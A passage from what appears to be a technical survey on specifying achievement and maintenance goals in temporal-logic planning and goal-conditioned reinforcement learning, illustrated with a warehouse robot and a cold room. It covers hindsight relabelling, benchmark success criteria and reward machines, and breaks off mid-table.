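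If any plan satisfies the goal, the method finds one. There are finitely many combinations of world state and automaton state, so an infinite plan that satisfies the goal must return to some accepting combination, and the agent could repeat the steps between two visits forever. For □◇open ∧ □◇¬open, the lasso has no steps before its loop, which consists of opening the door and shutting it.

Patrizi and colleagues tested the method on a simulated creature that lives on a grid. It must never become too hungry, thirsty or weak, and it must keep leaving its partner and returning. The planner found a plan in 31 seconds on a 3 × 3 grid and in 949 seconds on a 5 × 5 grid, but ran out of memory on larger ones. The 5 × 5 plan had 115 steps, of which about a third were the creature's own actions and the rest were bookkeeping. They also tested goals that require bringing about each of several conditions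 again and again in standard planning domains. The planner solved all 100 problems in the Gripper domain, where a robot carries balls between rooms, but only 99 of 243 in a logistics domain.

An ordinary delivery also fits this scheme if the agent has an action that does nothing. The plan then includes a loop that repeats this action after the delivery.

### Using infinite-trace tools on finite traces

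Much LTL software expects infinite traces. A user with a finite trace can pad it with extra states in which only a marker, *end*, is true. De Giacomo, De Masellis and Montali (2014), in *Reasoning on LTL on Finite Traces*, ask when this is safe. They call a formula *insensitive to infiniteness* if it is true of a finite trace exactly when it is true of the padded one.

The table compares the conventions on traces of p, where p is again "the crate is in the cold room":

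| Formula | Trace | Stop | Repeat last state | Pad with *end* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| □p | 1111 | yes | yes | no |
| ◇¬p | 1111 | no | no | yes |
| □◇p | 0111 | yes | yes | no |
| □(p → ○p) | 0111 | no | yes | no |

Padding removes the crate from the model after the last real state. This makes □p false and ◇¬p true, even though the crate never left the room.

De Giacomo and colleagues give an automatic test for insensitivity. They rewrite the formula so that its operators ignore the padding. For example, □g becomes □(g ∨ end), and ◇g becomes ◇(g ∧ ¬end). The original formula is insensitive if it agrees with the rewritten one on every padded trace, which any checker for ordinary LTL can determine.

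They applied the test to DECLARE, a language for describing business processes with temporal constraints. All but one of its standard patterns passed. That one was meant to stop task b from directly following task a. Its formula was □(a ≡ ○¬b), where ≡ means "exactly when". On a finite trace, the formula also prevents a from being the last task. According to De Giacomo and colleagues, no published informal description of DECLARE had mentioned this.

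For PDDL3, they prove insensitivity for constraints whose conditions are *guarded*, meaning that they can be true only in states where at least one fact is true. Padding states have no true facts, so they cannot make `(sometime p)` true. The exception they name is `(always p)`, which padding makes false. By their definitions, `(at end p)` should be another exception, because it refers to the last state and a padded trace has no last state. It becomes insensitive if the modeller marks the last real state with a fact that holds only there.

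"The door is shut" is unguarded in the cold-room model because it is the negation of *open*. Adding "and some fact is true" would guard it but also make it false at the start, when the door is shut and all four facts are false. The modeller can avoid this with an extra fact that is true in every real state. An unguarded condition is sometimes harmless. For example, `(always (not (damaged)))` has the same value with and without the padding states, because they contain no damage.

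### A room that warms by itself

So far only the agent has changed the world. Now suppose the cold room stores vegetables and has a cooler that the robot can switch on or off at each step. The temperature is a whole number from 0 to 10 °C. With the cooler off, the room warms by one degree per step until it reaches 10. With the cooler on, it cools by one or two degrees per step, and the robot cannot predict which.

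The robot needs a policy, because a sequence of settings fixed in advance cannot respond to what the cooler does, and the last state does not repeat once the robot stops acting. The robot can also now *preserve* something in von Wright's sense. For example, at 5 degrees, turning on the cooler keeps the room from reaching 6.

Singh, in *Applying the Mu-Calculus in Planning and Reasoning about Action*, defines achievement and maintenance for worlds of this kind. For a set of states Z, let C(Z) be the set of states in which the agent has an action whose possible outcomes all lie in Z. In those states the agent can guarantee that the next state is in Z. If P is the set of states where p is true and the agent always knows the current state, then:

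- the agent can achieve p from a state if p is true there, or if the agent can guarantee a next state from which it can achieve p;
- the agent can maintain p from a state if p is true there, and the agent can guarantee a next state from which it can maintain p.

These definitions are circular, and *fixpoints* resolve the circularity. A fixpoint of a function on sets is a set that the function leaves unchanged. The states from which the agent can achieve p are the *least* fixpoint of P ∪ C(Z), the smallest set Z that equals P ∪ C(Z). The states from which it can maintain p are the *greatest* fixpoint of P ∩ C(Z).

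The choice matters because each function may have several fixpoints. For maintenance, the empty set is always a fixpoint, and choosing it would mean that no agent can maintain anything. For achievement, the set of all states is a fixpoint as long as the agent can always do something. If the cooler were broken and the room at 6 degrees, the robot could never get the temperature down to 4, but the set of all temperatures would still be a fixpoint of P ∪ C(Z). Under the greatest fixpoint, an agent that never succeeds would therefore count as successful. The least fixpoint includes only states from which success takes a bounded number of steps.

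To compute the least fixpoint, start with the empty set and apply the function until nothing changes. To compute the greatest, start with all states. For the cold room this gives:

| Round | Maintain 3–5 °C | Maintain 3–4 °C | Reach 3–4 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | {3, 4, 5} | {3, 4} | {3, 4} |
| 2 | {3, 4, 5} | {3} | {2, …, 5} |
| 3 | {3, 4, 5} | ∅ | {1, …, 6} |

The robot can maintain a temperature of 3 to 5 degrees from any starting point in that range. It leaves the cooler off at 3 and 4, after which the temperature rises to 4 and 5 respectively, and turns it on at 5, after which the temperature falls to 4 or 3.

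It cannot maintain the band from 3 to 4. At 4 degrees, leaving the cooler off leads to 5 and turning it on may lead to 2, so the second round removes 4. At 3 degrees, the only way to stay inside the band was to let the room warm to 4, so the third round removes 3.

But the robot can bring the room into this band from any temperature. The range in the last column widens by one degree at each end per round, so a room n degrees outside the band reaches it within n steps.

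To reach a condition p and then keep it true, the agent must achieve a state from which it can maintain p, which nests one fixpoint inside the other. From 8 degrees, the robot can reach both the band from 3 to 5 and the band from 3 to 4, but it can maintain only the first.

### Luck, knowledge and the other player

Singh rejects simpler definitions of maintenance. One requires p to remain true on every possible future, whatever the agent does. This is too strict because it excludes the band from 3 to 5, which the robot could ruin by turning on the cooler at 3 degrees. Another requires only that p remain true on some possible future. This is too lenient because it admits the band from 3 to 4. The temperature could alternate between 3 and 4 if the cooler happened to cool by one degree every time, but the robot cannot make that happen.

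*The Planning Spectrum* (2011) distinguishes strong, weak and strong cyclic versions of a maintenance goal. The weak version requires success only on some futures. The paper models plan execution as a game in which an opponent and a helper take turns controlling how events unfold. If the opponent moves first, it breaks the maintenance goal whenever a violation is possible. The helper can't undo this on a later turn, because "always p" has already failed. A later turn can help with an achievement goal, since a late success still counts.

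Singh's full definitions also require the agent to know that p is true and to know an action that will let it continue. Suppose the robot's thermometer breaks when the room is at 3 degrees. The robot can safely leave the cooler off for two steps and then turn it on, after which the room is at 3 or 4. It can safely leave the cooler off for one more step, which leads to 4 or 5. Now no action is safe at both temperatures, since "off" could lead to 6 and "on" could lead to 2. With a thermometer, the robot could have kept the room between 3 and 5 degrees indefinitely.

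### Returning after a disturbance

The owner of the vegetables may not mind if the room briefly leaves the 3-to-4 band. Under the policy described above, the room leaves only by warming from 4 to 5 and returns one step later, so it spends at least half its time in the band. The policy satisfies □◇p for this band, but no policy can guarantee ◇□p. The two formulas are equivalent on finite traces but differ on infinite ones, so the owner has to choose between them.

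Nakamura, Baral and Bjäreland argued in *Maintainability* (2000) that stability, a notion they took from research on discrete event systems and temporal logic, is too strong for an agent's maintenance goals. Baral, Eiter and colleagues developed their alternative, *k-maintainability*, in *Maintenance Goals of Agents in a Dynamic Environment* (2008). It distinguishes the agent's actions from *exogenous events*, which are changes that come from outside. A policy k-maintains a condition if the agent always gets back to it within k steps, as long as no exogenous event interferes in that time.

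Without outside interference, the cold room needs k = 1 for the band from 3 to 4 degrees. Suppose workers sometimes open the door, and each opening warms the room by two degrees, up to the limit of 10. After enough openings, the room is at 10 degrees. If the cooler lowers the temperature by only one degree per step, reaching 4 takes six steps, so the band is 6-maintainable but not 5-maintainable.

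The number k limits how long the room may stay too warm once the door stays shut, whereas □◇p sets no limit. But k-maintainability is weaker in another respect. If workers open the door at least once every six steps, the robot meets its obligation even if the room never returns to the band. An owner who adopts this definition therefore needs to know how often the door opens.

Finding such a policy takes comparatively little computation. Baral and Eiter's algorithm, in *A Polynomial-time Algorithm for Constructing k-Maintainable Policies*, either constructs a policy or reports that none exists. Saribatur, Baral and Eiter later used the idea to check existing policies in *Reactive Maintenance Policies over Equalized States in Dynamic Environments*. They ask whether an agent that sometimes has to stop and revise its actions can still maintain its main goal if the environment doesn't interfere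 for a while.

### Doing and trying

An owner who wants the room between 3 and 4 degrees might also tell the robot to do its best. *Planning with a Language for Extended Goals* (Dal Lago, Pistore and Traverso, 2002) introduces a goal language for such instructions. The language distinguishes reaching a condition from maintaining it. It also distinguishes "do", which requires success whatever happens, from "try", which requires the agent to keep success possible where it can. Goals can also specify what to do after a failure.

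For the band from 3 to 4 degrees, the combinations lead to different behaviour:

| Instruction | Can the robot comply? | What it does at 4 °C |
|---|---|---|
| Do reach | yes, from any temperature | nothing further, since it has succeeded |
| Do maintain | no | – |
| Try to maintain | yes | turns the cooler on, which may lead to 3 |
| Try to maintain, and after a failure do reach | yes | turns the cooler on, and if the room falls to 2, lets it warm again |

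The policy that recovers in one step keeps the cooler off at 4 degrees, so the temperature is certain to leave the band. A robot trying to stay inside the band turns the cooler on, because that is its only chance. But the room may then fall to 2 degrees, outside the wider band from 3 to 5 that the robot could have maintained.

LTL has no operator for "try", and a definition based on traces alone would not work, because whether something was an attempt depends on what else could have happened. For example, the temperature might rise from 3 to 4 degrees, then drop to 2 when the cooler is turned on. If the cooler sometimes cools by one degree, turning it on could be a failed attempt to stay inside the band. If it always cools by two, turning it on was never such an attempt, even though the trace is the same.

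Baral and Zhao show that LTL and several branching-time logics, which can refer to alternative futures, cannot express many intuitive goals when actions have uncertain effects. Their language, P-CTL*, adds the phrases "there is a policy" and "for all policies". A goal can then depend on what the agent can do, as in "keep the room between 3 and 4 degrees if some policy can guarantee it, and otherwise between 3 and 5".

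### Finite-trace methods for tasks without an end

Planning for an unending task in an unpredictable world is closely related to *reactive synthesis*, the automatic construction of a program that satisfies a specification whatever its environment does. For LTL specifications, the usual method translates the formula into a Büchi automaton and then makes the automaton deterministic. This second step is notoriously difficult and has held back practical use. LTLf avoids this difficulty because finite-trace automata are much easier to make deterministic, but it covers only tasks that end.

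Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues (2024), in *LTLf+ and PPLTL+*, extend the finite-trace methods to infinite traces. They write a condition on finite traces and then state which beginnings of the infinite trace must satisfy it. LTLf+ writes the finite conditions in LTLf, and PPLTL+ writes them in the past-time logic from the previous section, where a plain p means that p is true in the last state so far. For p, the four quantifiers give:

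| PPLTL+ | Which beginnings satisfy p | In LTL | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∀p | all | □p | always p |
| ∃p | at least one | ◇p | sometime p |
| ∀∃p | infinitely many | □◇p | p again and again |
| ∃∀p | all but finitely many | ◇□p | p for good, from some moment on |

On a finite trace, □◇p and ◇□p both reduce to "p in the last state", and the quantifiers restore the distinction. If the room starts at 3 °C, the policy that leaves the cooler off at 3 and 4 and turns it on at 5 satisfies ∀(3 to 5 °C) and ∀∃(3 to 4 °C). No policy guarantees ∃∀(3 to 4 °C). The owner can also require recovery within one step by writing ∀(outside → Y inside), where Y means "in the previous state". This formula requires the room to start inside the band and never be outside it for two states in a row.

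To construct a policy, Aminof and colleagues translate each finite condition into a deterministic finite automaton and run the automata in parallel. The task becomes a game between the agent and the environment. The winner depends on which automata visit certain marked states infinitely often. For ∀∃p, the agent must ensure that states where p is true are visited infinitely often, and for ∃∀p, that states where p is false are visited only finitely often.

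Both logics can express every property that LTL can. In the worst case, synthesis takes doubly exponential time for LTLf+, as it does for LTL, and singly exponential time for PPLTL+. PPLTL+ is not necessarily faster for a given LTL specification, though, because some LTL formulas become exponentially longer in PPLTL+, and some PPLTL+ formulas become exponentially longer in LTL. Checking whether a specification is satisfiable takes exponential space in the worst case for LTLf+, but only polynomial space for LTL and PPLTL+. The case for the new logics so far rests on these proofs and on the good performance of existing LTLf tools. Aminof and colleagues describe an efficient implementation only as a possibility.

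A specification can also describe how the environment behaves. Aminof and colleagues give the example of *fairness*, the assumption that if the agent takes an action infinitely often under the same conditions, every possible effect of that action occurs infinitely often. In the cold room, fairness rules out the lucky future in which the temperature alternates between 3 and 4 forever. In that future the cooler runs at 4 degrees infinitely often, so under fairness it would have to cool the room by two degrees, to 2, infinitely often.

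The position of a quantifier determines how long an obligation lasts. Aminof and colleagues write "reach the goal g while maintaining the safety condition s" as ∃(g ∧ H s), where H means "in every state so far". If g is delivering the crate and s is a temperature between 3 and 5 degrees, the robot must keep the temperature in that range until the crate arrives. It may then leave the cooler off, and the room will warm to 10 degrees with the crate inside. With ∃g ∧ ∀s, the robot must deliver the crate and keep the temperature in that range forever.

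## 1993 to 2026: learning to reach goals by reward

A planner needs a model of what each action does. For many robot tasks, such as pushing a box across a table with a gripper, nobody can write a precise enough model. Designers can instead use goal-conditioned reinforcement learning to train one policy for many goals by trial and error.

### The goal-conditioned decision process

The usual formalization is the *goal-conditioned Markov decision process*. Yang and Pajarinen (2025), in *Reachability Weighted Offline Goal-conditioned Resampling*, define it by six components:

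- S, A and G are the sets of states, actions and goals.
- P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. The process is "Markov" because this probability depends only on the current state and action, and not on anything earlier.
- r is the reward, which depends on the goal.
- γ, the discount factor, is the number between 0 and 1 by which a reward shrinks for each step of delay.

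A *goal map* φ assigns each state the goal it achieves. In a task with a box, the state s may contain the position and speed of every joint and object, while φ(s) is only the position of the box. The reward is 0 if the squared distance between φ(s) and the goal g is below a threshold, and −1 otherwise. Researchers call this reward *sparse* because it doesn't indicate whether the learner is getting closer to the goal. The learner looks for a policy that maximises the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, averaged over goals and starting states.

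### Hindsight relabelling

An untrained robot almost never reaches its goal, so nearly every reward is −1 and the learner cannot tell good actions from bad ones. The remedy relies on the fact that an action's effect does not depend on the agent's goal. A step taken toward one goal can therefore train the agent for any other goal whose reward can be computed. Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Reach Goals via Iterated Supervised Learning*, credit this observation about reusing experience to Leslie Pack Kaelbling's *Learning to Achieve Goals* (1993).

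In 2015, Tom Schaul and colleagues extended value functions to many goals with *universal value function approximators*. They trained one neural network to estimate the value Q(s, a, g) for all goals g. This value is the discounted sum of rewards that follows action a in state s when the goal is g.

*Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) combined the two ideas. After each episode, its algorithm stores every step in memory twice, once with the original goal and once with a goal that the robot achieved later in that episode. Suppose a warehouse robot should take a crate to the cold room but ends up in the packing hall. The goal map returns the room that contains the crate, and the reward depends on the state after the action.

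| Step | What the robot does | Crate afterwards | Reward, original goal "cold room" | Reward, relabelled goal "packing hall" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | picks up the crate | loading bay | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | carries it into the packing hall and knocks over a shelf | packing hall | −1 | 0 |
| 3 | puts it down | packing hall | −1 | 0 |

All three actions look equally bad with the original goal, but with the relabelled goal the second action brings the first reward of 0, so the learner finds out how to get a crate into the packing hall. As the network learns to reach more places, it can generalise to goals it has never achieved, including the cold room.

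Andrychowicz and colleagues illustrate the effect with a string of n bits. Each action flips one bit, and the reward is −1 until the string matches a target. A standard learner solved this for up to 13 bits (8,192 states), and the same learner with relabelling solved it for 50 bits (about 10¹⁵ states). In another test, a simulated robot arm had to push a box, slide a puck or lift a box to a point in the air. The learner solved all three tasks almost perfectly with relabelling and none without it. The best version relabelled each step with four or eight goals drawn from later states in the episode. The lifting policy, when transferred to a physical robot, succeeded in two of five trials, and in all five after retraining with noisy position estimates.

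They also tried rewarding the arm for reducing the distance to the target. This failed on all three tasks, with or without relabelling. They suggest this was partly because such a reward punishes moving the box in the wrong direction, and in some runs the arm learned not to touch the box at all. These results date from 2017, but hindsight relabelling is still in use. For example, all the agents that Serris, Doncieux and Sigaud compare in *A tale of two goals* (2025) rely on it.

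### An outcome counts however the agent reached it

The goal map returns only the crate's room, so step 2 earns a relabelled reward of 0 whether the robot knocks the shelf over or walks around it. If walking around it takes longer, the discounted sum is higher for knocking it over. A relabelling algorithm thus turns every outcome into a success for some goal, and how the robot reaches that outcome affects the sum only through the time it takes.

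Ghosh and colleagues took relabelling further in goal-conditioned supervised learning. Their method treats every recorded episode as an expert's demonstration of how to reach the states that the episode reached, and trains the policy to imitate it, without estimating values. In the example, the recording becomes a demonstration of how to reach a state where the crates are in the packing hall and the shelf has fallen. Ghosh and colleagues prove that in a deterministic environment, perfect imitation of sufficiently varied data yields a policy that is optimal for being at the goal at the end of the episode. The proof does not cover environments with chance, where a recorded success may have been luck.

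Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Learning from Success and Failure*, object that this method discards what a failed episode shows about the original goal. Andrychowicz and colleagues also keep the original goal in memory, but pure imitation does not use it. A robot that habitually turns left therefore keeps collecting successful demonstrations of turning left. To correct this, Zhang and colleagues evaluate each episode twice, once as a success for the state it reached and once against the goal the agent was pursuing. A second network learns from the recordings which states lie close together in time, and the policy becomes less likely to repeat actions that led to a state far from the original goal. They report that their method matches or outperforms the leading relabelling methods on several tasks. The correction depends only on where the episode ended, so it does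 not discourage knocking over the shelf either.

### Three objectives under one name

Researchers describe all these methods as learning to reach goals, but they use at least three different objectives:

- **First arrival.** The agent should arrive in as few steps as possible, and the episode ends when it does.
- **The last step.** The agent should be at the goal when the episode ends. Ghosh and colleagues maximise the probability of this.
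- **Discounted time at the goal.** The agent receives a reward for every step at the goal, and later rewards count for less.

Two policies for moving a gripper to a target show the difference. Policy B moves slowly, arrives at step 5 and stays. Policy C arrives at step 1 but overshoots, and from then on it is at the target only every second step. Let the reward be 1 for each step at the target, and multiply the reward at step t by γᵗ. The totals over an endless run are then:

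- B: γ⁵ + γ⁶ + γ⁷ + … = γ⁵/(1 − γ)
- C: γ + γ³ + γ⁵ + … = γ/(1 − γ²)

| Objective | B | C | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First arrival | step 5 | step 1 | C |
| At the target at step 50 | yes | no | B |
| Discounted time, γ = 0.9 | 5.90 | 4.74 | B |
| Discounted time, γ = 0.8 | 1.64 | 2.22 | C |

The two totals are equal when γ is about 0.857. The learner prefers the gripper that stays when γ is higher, and the one that keeps leaving when γ is lower. The goal is the same target position throughout, and nobody specified when setting it whether the gripper should stay there, so the learner's preference depends on the discount factor.

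Designers usually set the discount factor for other reasons. Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) present *OGBench*, a benchmark for learning to reach goals from recorded data. They varied the discount factor across the benchmark but kept each method's other settings for learning values the same. They describe the objective as reaching any state from any other in the fewest steps, which favours C, but their formula for it is the expected discounted time at the goal, which favours B if the discount factor is 0.9.

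In practice, the same policy is often best under all three objectives. If the gripper can arrive at step 1 and stay, doing so is best under all three, with a discounted total of 9 at γ = 0.9. In a maze, an agent can normally take the shortest route and then stand still. The objectives conflict when an agent cannot both arrive quickly and stay, or cannot stay at all. The robot in the previous section succeeds completely if only first arrival counts, because it could bring its room to between 3 and 4 °C from any temperature, but it had no way to guarantee that the temperature stayed in that range.

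Whether an episode ends when the agent reaches the goal is part of the task, so Serris and colleagues include a set of terminal states in their definition of the decision process. They contrast a maze, where the task ends on arrival, with balancing a pole, which has to stay upright until time runs out. If training episodes end on arrival, the learner gets no reward for anything it might do afterwards, so it has no reason to learn to stay there.

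How episodes end also affects the choice between rewards of 1 and 0 and rewards of 0 and −1. On an endless run, switching between them changes every policy's total by the same amount. But some episodes end in failure, as when a walking robot falls over. With a reward of −1 per step and γ = 0.9, a robot that never arrives collects −10 in total, one that arrives at step 5 collects about −4.1, and one that falls on its first step collects only −1, so the learner has an incentive to fall. With rewards of 1 and 0, which Serris and colleagues use, the robot gains nothing by falling.

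Ghosh and colleagues argue for the last-step objective on the grounds that it favours stable and safe behaviour over risky shortcuts, where "safe" means likely to reach the goal in time. Their policy also takes the number of remaining steps as an input, so it could move the crate in and out of the cold room all day, as long as the crate is inside at the end. The goal is therefore "p at the end", as in STRIPS.

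Andrychowicz and colleagues scored the arm by the object's position at the end of each episode, but during training they discounted the final step like any other, as if the episode would continue. Their learner therefore estimated discounted time at the goal over an endless future, which was a different objective from the one they tested. With their discount factor of 0.98, B would score 45.2 and C 24.7, so this training strongly favoured staying at the goal.

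### Discounting as a random inspection

*Contrastive reinforcement learning*, which Benjamin Eysenbach and colleagues introduced in 2022, makes the role of the discount factor γ easier to see. As Park and colleagues describe it, a neural network takes a state, an action and a candidate goal, and learns to tell whether the candidate is a later state from the same recording or a random state from the whole dataset. To pick the later state, the algorithm looks k steps ahead, drawing k with probability (1 − γ)γᵏ⁻¹.

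The ideal output of the network is

f(s, a, g) = log [p(g | s, a) / p(g)]

Here p(g | s, a) is the probability that the agent is at the goal g after the randomly drawn number of steps, and p(g) is how common g is in the data. Since p(g) is the same for every action, the action with the highest output is most likely to put the agent at g after that number of steps.

This probability is the discounted time at the goal multiplied by a constant, (1 − γ)/γ. In the example, it is 66% for B and 53% for C at γ = 0.9, and 41% for B and 56% for C at γ = 0.8. Discounting is therefore equivalent to an inspection at a random time. The inspector comes after ten steps on average with γ = 0.9, and after five with γ = 0.8, when B has often not arrived yet. An owner who knows how soon somebody will need the crate could choose the discount factor accordingly.

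Researchers call these methods *occupancy-based*, because they estimate how much of the future the agent spends in each state. If the drawn moment lies beyond the end of the recording, OGBench's implementation uses the final moment instead. This has the same effect as Bacchus and Kabanza's idling convention. A recording that stops with the crate in the cold room counts as if the crate stayed there.

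Other methods interpret the value as a distance. *Quasimetric* reinforcement learning estimates the smallest number of steps from one state to another, using the fact that a detour through a third state cannot take fewer. Yang and Pajarinen point out that the distance interpretation, unlike the occupancy interpretation, assumes that the episode ends at the goal. The distance to a goal does not depend on whether the agent can stay there or only pass through.

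Yang and Pajarinen use the distance interpretation. Training on recorded data usually pairs recorded steps with random goals, many of which can't be reached from the state in that step. Their method trains a classifier to estimate from the value function whether a goal is reachable, then draws reachable goals more often. They tested it on six simulated tasks with a robot arm or hand. The largest improvement in performance was nearly 50% over the baseline, on turning a block in the hand. Because their episodes end on success, this is an improvement in reaching goals, not in staying there.

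### How benchmarks define success

*Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced the Fetch tasks, a widely used set of tests with a simulated robot arm. It defines the goal as a point in space and sets the reward to 0 if the object (or, in one task, the gripper) is within 5 cm of that point and −1 otherwise. The arm takes 25 actions per second. In the simplest task, according to *Exploring Restart Distributions* (2018), an episode lasts 50 steps and does not end when the gripper reaches its target. The gripper therefore has to hold its position for at most two seconds.

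The reward does not determine how researchers score the finished policy. Andrychowicz and colleagues scored similar tasks by whether the goal was met at the end of the episode. *To the Max* (2024) instead counts an episode of a Fetch task as successful if the goal was reached at any time. Its learner maximises the highest reward in an episode rather than the sum, so a brief visit to the goal can be worth as much as a long stay. It learned to push a box and slide a puck, but the standard version of the same algorithm failed.

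In AntMaze, a simulated four-legged robot walks to a location in a maze. Park and colleagues adapted it for OGBench from D4RL, an older collection that tests only one start and one destination. In OGBench, each episode ends as soon as the robot arrives, and only its location counts, so it would succeed even if it arrived on its back.

Newer work still counts brief visits as success. Meta-World is a set of tasks in which a robot arm manipulates objects. *Benchmarking Massively Parallelized Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Robotics Tasks* (2025) keeps Meta-World's original rule that the object only has to be close to the target at some moment, and acknowledges that this is less strict than checking at the end. In *SOLE-R1* (2026), robots learn from rewards that a model generates by reasoning about video. The paper counts success at any step, including when the robot lifts an object only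 briefly, and describes this as consistent with earlier work.

| Evaluation | When the goal must hold | Can a robot leave the goal and still pass? |
|---|---|---|
| Arm tasks of Andrychowicz and colleagues | at the end of the episode | only if it has returned by then |
| Fetch tasks in *To the Max* | at any step | yes |
| OGBench, including AntMaze | on arrival, which ends the episode | the test stops too early to tell |
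| Meta-World | at any step | yes |
| *SOLE-R1* | at any step | yes |

Success at any step corresponds to "sometime p", and success at the last step to "p at the end". None of these evaluations tests whether the robot reaches p and keeps it true from then on. Simulators record every state, so researchers could easily report the fraction of time the robot spends at the goal after first reaching it.

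Reaching the goal may be a hard enough test for comparing learning algorithms. In OGBench's 2024 results, contrastive learning reached the goal in 83% of episodes in the large ant maze but in only 3% on a 3 × 3 puzzle in which a robot arm presses buttons. Goal-conditioned implicit Q-learning, which estimates the value of the best possible policy, succeeded in 34% and 95%, respectively. But because every episode ended on arrival, these percentages do not show whether a method based on occupancy produces agents that stay at the goal longer.

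One OGBench maze tests whether luck misleads a learning method. It is the same size as the large maze but has teleporters that send the robot to one of three exits at random, one of which is a dead end. A method that learns only from the lucky trips will overestimate this route. The best method in the large maze had a success rate of 91% there but 42% in the teleporter maze, and contrastive learning fell from 83% to 53%. The two mazes also differ in other ways, so luck may not explain the whole drop.

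### What the goal map leaves out

In the arm tasks of Andrychowicz and colleagues, the state contains the angles and speeds of all joints and the position, rotation and speed of every object. The goal map keeps only the position of one object. A box that passes through the target at speed therefore counts as having reached it at that step, just like a box at rest there. The reward also doesn't depend on whether the box is upside down or on what happened to everything else on the table.

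Omitted details can also make a later goal unreachable. Suppose the robot must first bring the crate to the cold-room door and then take it inside. If the door opens outwards and the robot sets the crate down right in front of it, the robot reaches the first goal but blocks the second. Serris and colleagues study this problem in systems where a planner supplies a series of intermediate goals. A policy given only the current goal is not rewarded for leaving the crate clear of the door. They therefore give the policy two goals at a time and reward it for each one it reaches. In most of their tests, which involved navigation and pole balancing, a policy given the next two goals learned faster and more reliably than the alternatives, including one given the next goal and the final one. The reward still covers only details that matter for the second goal, so the robot would learn to keep the crate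 clear of the door, but not clear of a fire exit that it never has to use.

Designers can avoid choosing a goal map by making the goal a complete state or a camera image. Park and colleagues do this in OGBench because it requires no knowledge of the task, so any state in a recording can serve as a goal. But a complete state specifies too much. In the cold-room model, four states satisfy "the crate is inside and the robot is not holding it", and a complete-state goal selects only one. If that state has the door open, the robot has to leave it open, whether or not the owner cares. An image may also fix the position of the robot's arm and the shadows on the floor.

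OGBench works around this by ignoring most of the goal when it scores an episode. The agent receives a full state as its goal, but in the arm tasks the score depends only on the objects, not on the arm's pose or the cubes' rotation. The evaluation thus uses a goal map that the agent is not given. To remove this mismatch, Park and colleagues also provide versions of the tasks in which the agent receives only the relevant information, such as the cubes' positions.

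Neither kind of goal restricts what the robot does before reaching it. A full state can require that the shelf be standing at the end, but the robot may still knock the shelf over and pick it up again.

### Goals as reward functions

In *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020) define a goal much more broadly, as a pair (z, R), where z is a compact code that the policy receives as input and R is a reward function that measures progress towards the goal. They describe goals as constraints on one or several consecutive states. This definition covers a target position, an instruction such as "find a red object or a wooden one", and "keep the crate inside for sixty steps". It also covers "deliver the crate without knocking anything over", because a reward function can subtract points for a fallen shelf.

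The drawback of this generality is that somebody has to supply R. One formula covers every goal when the goals are target positions, but when they are instructions in ordinary language, deciding whether the agent has succeeded can be a hard problem. Colas and colleagues are mainly interested in agents that invent their own goals, and such an agent also has to learn how to recognise success. If it learns this wrongly, it will pursue the wrong outcome while measuring steady progress.

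Relabelling also becomes harder. Andrychowicz and colleagues assume that for any state, the algorithm can easily find a goal it achieves. No single state achieves "inside for sixty steps", so the algorithm would have to examine a stretch of the recording. The policy also chooses actions from the current state, which doesn't show how many of the sixty steps have passed, so the designer has to add a counter to the state, as the planning translations did with automata and flags. Zhang and colleagues accordingly limit their method to goals that an agent can compare with states, and exclude temporal-logic formulas unless someone can translate them into observable states, waypoints or properties of the trace that a rule can check.

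## 1996 to 2026: temporal goals for learning agents

Suppose a warehouse robot must go to the weighing station, then to the cold room, and never enter the packing hall, where people work. No reward that depends only on the current state can express this order, because the robot's state in the cold room is the same whether or not it went to the weighing station first. A policy that chooses actions from the current state alone has a similar problem. In the corridor between the weighing station and the cold room, the robot should turn towards the weighing station if it hasn't been there yet and towards the cold room if it has, but its current state is the same in both cases.

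A reward is *non-Markovian* if it depends on earlier states. The usual remedy is again to add a record of the relevant history to the state.

### Rewards for histories

Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove (1996), in *Rewarding Behaviors*, give the example of a robot that should receive a reward for delivering coffee only if somebody asked for it. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Markovian Rewards* (2019) explains that a robot with no record of requests may learn to make coffee always or never, depending on how often people want coffee and how large the penalty is for making it. For instance, suppose 30% of visitors ask for coffee, a requested coffee earns a reward of 1, and making any coffee carries a penalty of 0.2. Serving everybody earns 0.1 per visitor on average and serving nobody earns 0, so the robot serves everybody. If the penalty rises to 0.4, it serves nobody. A robot that remembers requests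 would earn 0.24 per visitor at the lower penalty and 0.18 at the higher one.

Bacchus and colleagues define the reward by a list of formulas, each paired with a number. In every state, the agent receives the numbers paired with all formulas that are true of the history so far. The formulas use past-time operators because a reward should depend only on what has already happened. The robot's task becomes "B ∧ once A ∧ H ¬C", where H means "in every state so far".

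This notation also separates several meanings of "achieve G". The table shows the total reward, without discounting, if each formula is worth 1 and G is "the crate is in the cold room":

| The agent receives 1 in every state where | 0010 | 0101 | 0111 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G is true | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| G is true for the first time | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| G is true or was true earlier | 2 | 3 | 3 |

Only the first version encourages the agent to keep G true, provided that no other behavior earns more reward. Bacchus and colleagues point out that this version is often not what people intend when they specify a goal. They also regard a goal that is always desirable as a leftover from classical planning, and expect agents in continuous operation to respond mostly to requests. The reward for meeting a request can depend on how quickly the agent responds. If three formulas each give a reward of 1, for delivery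 within one, two and three steps of the request, the robot earns 3 for delivering in one step, 2 for two steps and 1 for three.

Their algorithm labels each state with a formula that records enough history to determine the rewards. The result is an ordinary decision process, which standard methods can solve. But the algorithm needs a complete model of the process, which a learning agent does not have.

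### A reward machine for "A, then B, never C"

Rodrigo Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced *reward machines* for learning agents in 2018. As Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, define it, a reward machine has a finite set of states, a starting state and possibly some terminal states. At each step, a *labelling function* reports which propositions are true in the environment. The machine then moves to its next state and outputs a reward. This machine describes the robot's task:

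| Machine state | Robot enters | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ (A not yet visited) | A | u₁ | 0 |
| u₀ | C | failed | 0 |
| u₀ | B or anywhere else | u₀ | 0 |
| u₁ (A visited) | B | done | 1 |
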